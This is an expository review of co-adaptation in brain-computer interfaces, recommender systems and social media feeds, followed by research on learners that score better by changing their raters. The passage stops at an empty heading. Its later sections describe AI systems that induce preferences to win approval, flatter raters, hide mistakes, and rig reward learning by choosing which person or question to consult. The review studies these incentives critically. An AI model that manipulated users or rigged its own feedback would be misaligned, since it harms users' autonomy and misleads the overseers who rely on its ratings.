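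Madduri gives each side a cost made up of the tracking error and a penalty on its own size:

user's cost = (1 − DE)² + λ_E E²

decoder's cost = (1 − DE)² + λ_D D²

When both penalties equal λ, the two sides can settle at D = E = √(1 − λ), which puts the cursor at 1 − λ. With λ = 0.25, the cursor stops at 0.75. Both sides stop learning short of the target because reaching it would increase each side's effort penalty by more than it would reduce the error.

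A heavier penalty on the decoder alone makes it less sensitive, so the user has to supply a stronger signal. As predicted, the experiment found that effort, meaning how strongly a person's muscle activity responded to what was on the screen, was significantly higher with the heavier penalty. Given the more sensitive decoder, some people relaxed and kept the cursor at about the same speed, others worked as hard as before and went faster, and the rest did some of both. Madduri sorted these groups by eye, but suggests that they may reflect personal preferences between effort and speed, which the model leaves out.

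The lack of any effect on tracking is weaker support for the model than it appears, because Madduri had tried several penalties beforehand and deliberately chose two that would not affect tracking error.

The starting decoder had less influence than the model predicted. In the equations, D and E work just as well when both are negative, so a decoder that starts reversed should lead people to reverse their muscle activity. They didn't, probably because they already had habits about which way to move. Those habits would act like the pull towards x₀ in the simple model.

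### Why a fast decoder did worse

Madduri's equations also limit how fast the two sides can learn. Suppose each side moves down the slope of its own cost, the user at rate α_E and the decoder at rate α_D. With λ = 0.5, each step near the settling point multiplies the user's remaining distance by 1 − 2α_E and the decoder's by 1 − 2α_D. Both distances shrink only if each rate is between 0 and 1.

The two limits are independent at λ = 0.5 because one side's error happens not to affect the other's next step at that value. At λ = 0.25, the same equations make the limits depend on each other. If both sides learn at the same rate α, an error in which both are too strong is multiplied by 1 − 3α at each step, so α must stay below 2/3 for the error to shrink. In general, then, a safe learning rate for the decoder depends on how fast the user is learning.

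Nobody could use the theory to predict which decoder speeds would be too fast in practice, because the users' learning rates were unknown. Madduri tested three decoder speeds in a pilot, and only the fastest harmed control. Madduri also describes a 2017 study by Müller and colleagues in which people tracked a target with a mouse, and performance was likewise best when the machine's learning rate was within a certain range.

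In the main experiment, the fast decoder may have kept changing before people could learn it. A user tracks perfectly when the decoder turns their muscle activity into the exact movement of the target. Pairs of encoder and slow decoder approached this ideal over a trial, while pairs with the fast decoder moved away from it. The evidence about the users themselves is less direct, because Madduri had to infer their encoders from data collected while the decoder was also changing. Waggoner (2026) objects in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that such data do not identify the user's adaptation.

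Noise could be a simpler explanation. A decoder that moves three-quarters of the way towards a fit based on 20 seconds of noisy muscle signals will pick up a lot of the noise, which would make tracking worse even for a user who had stopped learning. Madduri acknowledges this possibility. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could keep the decoder's speed the same but base each update on cleaner signals. If tracking recovered, noise was probably the cause.

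In the simple model, the person adapts less when the system learns faster, and Madduri's users did change less with the fast decoder. The press officer might welcome this, since she would keep her original taste, but someone learning to steer a cursor can end up with less skill. Slower learning is not always better, though. Madduri notes that many of the best decoders for implanted brain interfaces adapt quickly, perhaps because their users are more experienced.

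### Whether the machine should keep adapting

If a changing decoder can get in the user's way, engineers might do better to choose a good one and keep it fixed. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) make the theoretical case for this in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. These interfaces let people move a cursor or a prosthesis by changing their neural activity. Engineers had hoped that if both sides adapted, they would achieve something neither could alone. Merel and colleagues point out that an improvement while both are changing doesn't establish this, because either the decoder or the user might have produced all of it.

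They treat the problem as a search over pairs of encoder E and decoder D. Each pair has a loss L(E, D), made up of the average squared error and a penalty that keeps neural activity within limits a user could plausibly learn. If a user finds the best encoder for any decoder they are given, the best fixed decoder achieves

min over D of [min over E of L(E, D)]

An ideal user with the best fixed decoder reaches the lowest loss that any pairing of a decoder and a user's strategy can have. Co-adaptation also ends with such a pairing, so it can't do better. Engineers could freeze whatever decoder co-adaptation arrives at and give it to the user from the start, and an ideal user would learn to use it at least as well.

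Merel and colleagues computed such decoders for a common type of brain interface. They alternated between improving a simulated encoder and improving the decoder, which amounted to running an idealised co-adaptation in advance. They then tested the decoders on people using a simulated prosthesis. The people learned to use them and gained the expected improvement.

Later simulations seem to point the other way. De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, modelled users of devices that turn body movements into commands. For a given learning rate and starting point, a simulated user controlled the device more efficiently and settled sooner when the interface adapted too. A fairly broad range of interface learning rates gave the best efficiency. De Santis also cites a study of a more complex interface in which co-adaptation improved both efficiency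 and performance on a reaching task.

The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. De Santis asks whether adaptation improves on what the same user would have achieved without it, while Merel and colleagues compare it with the best possible fixed decoder. An adaptive interface can beat a mediocre fixed one and still fall short of the best. De Santis also treats efficient control as the goal, whereas Merel and colleagues minimise error.

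*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports a gain of about 20% in decoding accuracy from a six-hour experiment with ten people and a co-evolving decoder. This result can't settle the matter either, because it would count against Merel and colleagues' argument only if the gain were over the best fixed decoder after users had fully learned to use it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how well people learn. Merel and colleagues model an ideal user who finds the best encoder however hard the decoder is at first. Real users may settle for a poor strategy or give up. Suppose users reach an error of 2 cm after 40 hours of practice with a fixed decoder, while with an adaptive one they reach 4 cm within an hour and never improve. The fixed decoder is better in the long run, but someone who stops after an hour will never benefit from it. How a decoder changes during training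 can therefore matter as much as its final form. Madduri cites work in which gradual changes to the decoder helped people control brain interfaces that were hard to learn at first.

Adaptation also has limits. In another study that Madduri cites, 22% of 168 newcomers could not control a brain interface efficiently even with an adaptive decoder, possibly because they couldn't vary the signals it relied on.

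Engineers must also be able to find the best decoder in advance. Merel and colleagues say that their approach could fail if the calculation is too hard, or if engineers can't describe what the user is trying to do or is able to learn. They add, fairly, that not knowing enough about the user makes adaptive decoders hard to design too. But an adaptive decoder can at least respond to how a particular person behaves, which engineers must predict correctly when they design a fixed one.

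The argument also depends on the signals keeping the same statistical properties. Implanted electrodes may pick up different neurons from one day to the next, so the best decoder in January may be a poor one in June. A decoder that adapts to these changes can then outperform any fixed decoder. This is a strong practical reason to keep adapting the decoder, even when the user has nothing left to learn.

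*Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (2023) reports that completely retraining a decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional adjustments let people develop much the same skill as they would with a fixed decoder, even when the signals gradually drift.

All of this work takes the user's goal as given. A cursor either reaches the target or misses it, so engineers can score any pair of encoder and decoder against the same standard. Merel and colleagues also assume that the user knows this standard and wants to meet it. The press officer and her assistant have no such target. If she starts out wanting 100 words and ends up wanting 125, an assistant that writes 125 matches her new preference exactly but exceeds her old one by 25 words. The assistant's developers can't work out the best fixed assistant until they decide which preference to score it against.

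## Recommender systems and the tastes they learn from

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products each person sees. There is no independent standard for a good recommendation, so developers judge the system largely by what people click, watch or rate. Their tastes may change as they use it.

### The recommender loop

Developers train each new version of a recommender on people's clicks, and that version chooses what people see next. People can click only on what they see, so clicks depend on exposure as well as taste. Suppose a woman clicks on 30% of the political videos she sees and 20% of the comedy videos, and these rates never change. The recommender starts with an equal mix of the two. In each later round, politics' share of her feed equals its share of her clicks in the previous round. Politics gets 60% of her clicks in the first round, then 69%, 77%, 84% and 88%.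 Someone who looked only at her click history could conclude that she was becoming more interested in politics, even though her taste had not changed.

A viewer may click on more political videos because her feed shows her more of them, even if her taste hasn't changed. This is selective exposure. Anchoring can leave a similar record in her ratings. If the site displays a high predicted score beside each political video, she may rate those videos higher. If her taste has changed for good, she would still pick politics more often weeks after the feed had returned to an equal mix and the site had stopped showing predicted scores. The log is even harder to interpret when users click to steer later recommendations.

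Logs can also make a recommender look responsible for things people would have done anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. The same person might have searched for a hat a minute later. Estimates based on simply counting such clicks had attributed roughly 10–30% of site activity to recommenders, which is probably too high.

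### Ratings given beside a prediction

Some sites show users a prediction of how much they will like an item, then ask them to rate it. Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, studied whether the prediction affects the rating. In one of three experiments, people re-rated films with predictions on the screen. Cosley and colleagues found that people tended to rate towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate. Ratings were fairly consistent across different rating scales, so the prediction seems to have mattered more than the scale.

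People could also detect systems that manipulated their predictions. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, says in innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad* that a system that lies can gain some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term.

People re-rating an old film may lean on the prediction because they have half forgotten the film. Forgetting is a less likely explanation in the three laboratory experiments reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013). In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them. The researchers found that the effect was continuous and linear, so larger distortions of the prediction moved ratings proportionally further.

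A linear effect has a simple form. If t is the rating a person would give with no prediction on display, and p is the displayed prediction, then

rating = t + k(p − t)

where k is the strength of the anchor. Suppose k is 0.3 and the site predicts 4 stars for a film that the person would rate 3. She rates it 3.3. The prediction was wrong by a full star, but it misses her recorded rating by only 0.7, so developers who test predictions against such ratings will think their system more accurate than it is.

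If the site then replaces its prediction with her new rating, the error shrinks. It shows 3.3, she rates the film 3.09, and after a few more rounds the error is negligible. Repeated anchoring therefore doesn't have to make the error grow. But many recommenders also use one person's ratings to predict what similar people will like, so her 3.3 may affect predictions for other people before the error in her own becomes negligible.

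Seeing a predicted rating could raise a viewer's own rating of a film because she enjoys it more when she expects to, or because she only adjusts the number she reports. Asking her again a month later with the prediction hidden would show whether the shift lasts. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues investigate ways of displaying predicted ratings that might prevent the shift.

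### The same comics in a different order

Ratings can also depend on what a person has just seen. Many recommendation methods build on bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among several kinds of item and learn from the rating that follows each choice. The standard versions assume that a person's average enjoyment of each kind stays fixed. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on people recruited online.

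Participants all read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated each from 1 to 9. For 40 people, the series rotated, so each comic came from a different series than the one before. Another 38 people read the comics in blocks, finishing all ten from one series before starting the next. The table shows the average rating in the rotating order minus the average in the blocked order.

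| Series | Everyone | Daily comic readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gags | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office life | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Political, conservative | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Political, liberal | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |

Among all participants, the difference was statistically significant for the family series and both political ones. Daily readers gave higher ratings when each series came in a block, and less frequent readers gave higher ratings when the series rotated, a contrast that mostly disappears when ratings are averaged over everyone.

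The result is evidence against a fixed rating for each series, but it is less certain than the significance tests suggest. Liu, Zhou and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling individual ratings. This ignores that one person's ten ratings of a series tend to be high or low together, so the margins are probably too narrow. The comparison of reader types also rests on only 33 daily readers. In the blocked order, readers rated each series in one stretch of a session that lasted up to half an hour, so tiredness could have lowered the ratings of whichever series came last.

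Even if the differences are real, they needn't involve a change of taste. Someone who is tired of office jokes after ten in a row may enjoy them as much as ever the next day. But a recommender that learns from ratings as they arrive can't distinguish a temporary dip in ratings from a lasting one.

### What the early simulations assumed

Before the large feed experiments of recent years, researchers often studied the loop with simulated users. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney and colleagues (2017) simulated recommenders that learn from clicks on their own recommendations. According to *T-RECS* (2021), a later simulation tool, each item in this set-up has a true utility for each user, which users know only imperfectly. Users see a list, pay more attention to some positions than others, and pick one item. Some recommenders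 were trained once, and others were retrained repeatedly as clicks came in.

Chaney and colleagues found that the feedback loop made simulated users' behaviour more alike without a matching gain in utility. The users' true utilities stay fixed in the simulation, so their tastes can't have converged. Their choices became more alike because the recommenders showed them more similar things.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang and colleagues (2019) model users whose interests can change, and derive conditions under which those interests become extreme. In their model, a perfectly accurate recommender often makes this happen quickly. The best remedies they found were to show random items throughout and steadily add new items to the pool.

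Those conclusions depend on how interests respond to what people see. Suppose each click on a topic raises a person's interest by 0.1, and each item they ignore lowers it by 0.1. Someone who clicks 60% of the time gains 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 per item on average. As their interest rises, they click more often, and it rises faster. Someone who starts at 40% loses interest at an increasing rate in the same way. If people instead tire of what they click on, so that clicks lower interest and ignored items raise it, interest drifts back towards the middle from either side.

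A simulation can't show which rule describes real people, and the comics experiment suggests that different people may follow different ones. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interests are hidden, so anyone looking for such extremes in practice would first need a good measure of interest.

### YouTube's recommendations without the user

Critics have accused YouTube's recommender of leading viewers towards increasingly extreme politics. Viewing records alone can't show whether it does, because a viewer who watches more extreme videos may be following the recommendations or may be looking for such videos regardless. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used automated accounts that copied real people's viewing to separate the recommender's effect from viewers' own preferences (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023).

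The researchers drew the histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing a research company had recorded. For each of 125 histories, four bots logged in and watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three ignored the person's choices. One took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar, and the third took a random video from the homepage.

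On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person's viewing choices. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate, followed by the top sidebar video and then the rest of the sidebar.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how long YouTube kept recommending far-right videos after a viewer stopped watching them. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist viewer's. Far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, whether the bot had started with 30 videos or 120. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90 centrist videos, and they faded more slowly there for bots that had started with 120.

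This is good evidence about what YouTube recommended in early 2023. It applies only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender to reduce the spread of harmful videos. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, which may have affected the recommendations.

Bots have no tastes, however, so the experiment can't show whether recommendations change people's tastes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the difference between the videos a person watched and the recommended ones as that person's preference. But the real people had seen YouTube's recommendations while using the site. If earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the method would count that taste as the person's own.

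### Slanted recommendations and human viewers

Studying changes in attitude requires human viewers. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. In three of them, people used a site that looked like YouTube and showed real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. For some people, two of the four agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed, while for others, three agreed and one disagreed.

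The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. If everyone had picked at random, the slanted mix alone would have shifted viewing by about 12 points, so these changes could have happened without any change in taste.

Attitudes barely changed. The experiments could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, but most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. In one of the minimum-wage experiments, slanted recommendations made answers more conservative by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The remaining experiment assigned people to preset sequences of videos, some of which grew steadily more extreme, and its results were also consistent with minimal shifts.

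The questions could detect a change, since moderates' answers did depend on whether the researchers had started them on a liberal or a conservative video. The difference was sometimes two or three times the smallest effect of the recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect. But people watched for an average of 23 minutes and answered straight afterwards, so these results can't rule out a slower effect over months.

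### Changing real feeds

Social media feeds allow longer tests. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the prominence of sources that shared users' politics, and polarization did not change either.

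Later experiments changed feeds without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that reordered posts as they loaded. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostile political posts on X, formerly Twitter. A language model scored political posts on eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved any post with at least four of them. After three days with an unaltered feed, some of the 1,256 participants saw far fewer of these posts for a week, and others saw more.

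Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with people whose feeds were unaltered, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer the day after the experiment, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% intervals were wide, from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first group and from 0.2 to 4.8 for the second. About three-quarters of participants did not notice the extension affecting their use of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

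People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling about 5 points less angry, on a 100-point scale, in surveys inside the feed. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effect was probably short-lived. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the later survey asked how often people had felt angry over the past week rather than how angry they felt at that moment.

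In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months. The alternatives made changes such as promoting constructive posts or inserting news from reliable outlets. Taken together, they reduced an index of affective polarization, or hostility towards the other party, by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party.

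The effect is small and barely statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes the researchers tested. But the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Stray and colleagues reasonably describe the change as sustainable, because a platform could leave such a feed on indefinitely. However, the final survey took place while the altered feeds were still running, so they did not test whether the change would last without them.

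### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing persistence. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned users to one or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand and the rest the algorithmic one, so some users switched in each direction.

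The table shows the effect of switching feeds, in standard deviations, compared with staying on the same feed. For attitudes, a positive figure means more conservative views.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Attitudes to policies and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

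Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on engagement and attitudes, but switching it off did not. People who switched it on, for example, gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime and were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of change when people switched it off, since that comparison had about three times as many participants.

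Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those accounts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use may therefore keep seeing much of what it introduced. This could also help explain why the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no effect on attitudes.

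The explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off in separate groups, which had chosen different feeds beforehand. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure.

Even if the effect lasts after the algorithm is switched off, it may not be a lasting change of mind. Newly followed accounts can sustain an attitude by continuing to supply the posts that produced it. Similarly, if the press officer had saved some of the assistant's long drafts as templates, she might go on favouring long summaries after the assistant was switched off because she still saw one every morning. A washout, a period without the learner's influence, would have to remove the templates as well. On X, it would have to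 hide the accounts that people had followed because of the algorithm.

### Behaviour, ratings and attitudes

The evidence is strongest for effects on behaviour. Changing a recommender changes what people watch, how long they stay and whom they follow. Much of this can happen without any change in taste, because people are choosing from different options. New follows are more informative about taste, since they are choices about what to see in future, but people can follow only accounts they have come across.

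The experiments show that displaying a predicted rating can pull a user's own rating towards it, and they suggest that the order of items also affects ratings. Either effect can put a misleading rating into the training data, even if the effect disappears the next day.

Changing a feed sometimes shifts people's attitudes, usually by a small amount, and the result depends on what researchers change and what they ask. X's algorithm moved opinions on policy but not affective polarization, while removing hostile posts made people slightly warmer towards the other party. In the longer experiments on X and across the three platforms, people answered the final questions while still using their assigned feeds, and Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people only a day after their experiment ended. An attitude towards a party is also different from a taste for certain posts. To find out whether a feed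 had changed that taste, researchers would need to offer people the same balanced selection of posts before changing the feed and again some weeks after restoring it.

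## When a learner scores better by changing its rater

Changing a feed can change what people do and, to a small extent, what they think, but the feed experiments didn't test whether a recommender benefits from these changes. If people click more or give higher ratings after changing, training will favour whatever changed them, even if nobody intends it.

Suppose the developers of the press officer's assistant give two versions of it to two similar groups of users, who each receive 100 drafts a month. The first version writes the short drafts that people already like, and the average user approves 70 a month. The second writes long drafts and remarks in each one that careful professionals read the full version. Its users approve an average of 60 drafts in the first month, then come to prefer long drafts and approve 90 a month. After six months, the first version has earned 420 approvals per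 user and the second 510. The developers are selecting for approval, so they keep the second version, which earned more approvals because it changed its users' taste.

A learner can also raise its ratings without changing what raters want. It can appeal to preferences they already have, for example by flattering people who enjoy flattery, or it can mislead them about quality by hiding a mistake. Strictly speaking, a preference is induced only when what the rater wants has changed. In principle, revealing all the facts would distinguish a misled rater from one whose wants have changed. The misled rater should lower the rating after learning of the mistake, while the other would stand by it.

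### A rater whose scoring can change

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a learner that acts repeatedly and collects rewards. It has a single, fixed reward function. In their work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues extend it to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, which has five parts:

- S, the states the world can be in
- Θ, the evaluation states the person can be in
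- A, the actions the learner can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in evaluation state θ gives for that step

The learner's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. An evaluation state includes beliefs and emotions along with preferences, so the framework treats someone the learner has deceived the same as someone whose tastes have changed.

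The same step can earn different rewards from the same person at different times, so the objective must settle whose reward counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this. The most familiar is to add up the rewards that the person gives at each moment:

total = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Recommenders that developers train for long-term engagement do roughly this, because each click comes from the user as they are at the time.

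In one example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Doing nothing for a step returns him to his original state. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals are as follows.

| Number of steps | Show conspiracy theories every time | Do nothing |
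|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

Over H steps, influencing Bob earns 100 × (H − 2), so it pays from the third step.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the learner's policy with inaction, a policy that always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probability of any course their evaluation states could take, compared with inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person. In Bob's case, there is no such incentive with two steps, because leaving him alone is also optimal.

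These definitions don't determine whether the influence is bad. If the system encourages Bob to practise the piano, which he hates as a beginner and loves once he can play, the numbers could be the same as in a harmful case. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics of a case may not be enough to decide which influence is acceptable.

### When influence pays in the long run

Carroll and colleagues prove that influence eventually pays in a whole class of cases. The theorem has these conditions:

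- The process is finite, and the person has only two evaluation states, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after influence.
- Every action has a certain result, and the learner can reach a state in which one particular action switches the person to θ₁.
- The person can never switch back.

Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an endless run, with each step scored by the person as they are at that moment. Let s₀ be the starting state and s₁ the state just after the switch. The theorem applies if some policy π satisfies

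r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for a positive ε, where the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never switches the person. In words, the learner can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one. The objective then creates an influence incentive whenever the learner plans far enough ahead.

A learner can score better by changing its rater because it loses reward only during the change but earns more at every later step. If the learner gives up 60 points in total to change the rater, and its average reward then rises from 4 to 5 points per step, it breaks even after 60 steps at the higher reward and gains from then on.

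The theorem requires that the person can't switch back, which is a strong condition. Bob doesn't meet it, since he recovers whenever the system stops influencing him, but the system still scores better by influencing him because it can keep doing so. The theorem also concerns the best policy, which a real learner may never find. And it adds up scores from two versions of a person as if a point meant the same to both. That is philosophically doubtful, but training on user feedback usually works this way, since a thumbs-up counts the same before and after someone has changed.

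### How far ahead the learner plans

The planning horizon is the number of steps over which the learner adds up reward. A short horizon can be safer, as Bob's case seems to suggest. It leaves too little time for influence to make up for the reward lost in exerting it, and it prevents the learner from learning some kinds of influence at all. If it takes 20 conversations to change someone's mind, a learner that trains on 10 at a time can't learn how to do it.

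But a learner with a short horizon can also miss the later harm from its influence. Suppose a reader rates a clickbait headline 3 and an honest one 2, but after one piece of clickbait trusts the site less and rates everything 1 at most. A learner with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait. Over five steps, starting with clickbait scores at most 3 + 4 = 7 and showing only honest headlines scores 10, so a learner with a five-step horizon chooses the honest headline. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

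Even a one-step learner can score better by changing the person, if the person gives the rating afterwards. In RLHF, people usually rate a chatbot's response after reading it, so the response can affect them before they score it. If Bob rated the first conspiracy theory only after it had converted him, he would give it +100, and the system would be rewarded immediately for influencing him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this timing helps explain why RLHF can reward flattery, an air of authority or leaving out information. But flattery may only please raters, and leaving out information misleads them, so neither has to change what they want.

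A learner can also influence people's preferences without any incentive to do so. In earlier simulations of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues found that a recommender with a one-step horizon still drew users' preferences towards one spot, though less than one trained for long-term engagement. Its objective gave no weight to users' future preferences, so the shift was a side effect of serving their current ones.

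### Incentives that training can uncover

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that change their own future data. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance, hidden if the learning method would not find that behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. A recommender that looks one step ahead may be able to perform much better by changing its users, but its training keeps this incentive hidden.

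Krueger and colleagues built a very small test to find out which methods keep an incentive hidden. In it, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows the reward for each step.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step, whatever the previous move was. But a learner that always defects gets −0.5 a step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is like using a step to influence a rater, because it lowers the current reward and raises the next one. The researchers set their learners to maximise only the current reward, so a learner that works as intended should defect.

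Simple learners almost always defected. The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though no single copy looked beyond the current step. When a copy happens to keep cooperating, its previous cooperation raises its current score, so the method is more likely to select and copy it.

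This behavior can also arise without selection among copies. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It had made most of its cooperative moves during cooperative stretches, when rewards were higher, and most of its defections at other times, so the average reward for cooperating came out about as high as for defecting.

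Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed users' interests further and faster. It also changed the pool of users faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type remained. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see only better prediction. Because the simulation assumes the effect on people, it is evidence about training methods, not about readers. Moving learners between copies of their environment, so that none benefits from changes it has made, largely fixed the problem in the small test but did not work well for the recommender.

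Developers can do by hand what population-based training does automatically. If they release several versions of an assistant for a month and keep the one with the best ratings in the final week, they may select a version that has changed its users. This can happen even if they trained each version one response at a time.

### Choosing which answer to learn from

A learner that is still working out its goal can sometimes influence which goal it ends up with, without changing anyone. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. Banking is easier, so a child who wants to be a banker can get a reward of 10, while a child who wants to be a doctor can get only 1.

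Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the parents would say.

| The parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Can decide the goal, but doesn't change the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Decides the goal, and the child knows how | Riggable |

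A process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is riggable. An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition: the right reward function R must depend only on facts about the environment μ, which the agent discovers from its history h of actions and observations. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

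where the sum covers all the possible environments. When the parents agree, the child is finding out a fact. When they answer independently, they sometimes disagree, and the child's choice of parent then settles which goal is "right".

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that lowers its reward under every goal. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whether the goal is to become a banker or a doctor. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

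They also trained agents on a small grid with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. When both parents would say doctor, the agent learned not to ask. It stayed officially undecided and took the money, for an apparent score of 4.9, but it scored −0.1 by the standard of the advice it had avoided. When the parents answered independently, the agent asked the father because he was closer. The experimenters had decided that the mother's answer was the correct one, and by that standard this agent earned 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for one that always asked her.

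The parents never change their minds in this example, so rigging doesn't require changing anyone's preferences. The press officer's assistant could also rig its learning by choosing which question to ask her. She might say yes to "Is this quick enough to read?" and also to "Would you like every deadline included?" If long drafts earn higher scores, an assistant that treats her answer as its goal does best by asking only about deadlines. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Systems that learn continually from their users can be modified in this way.

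### Training on simulated users

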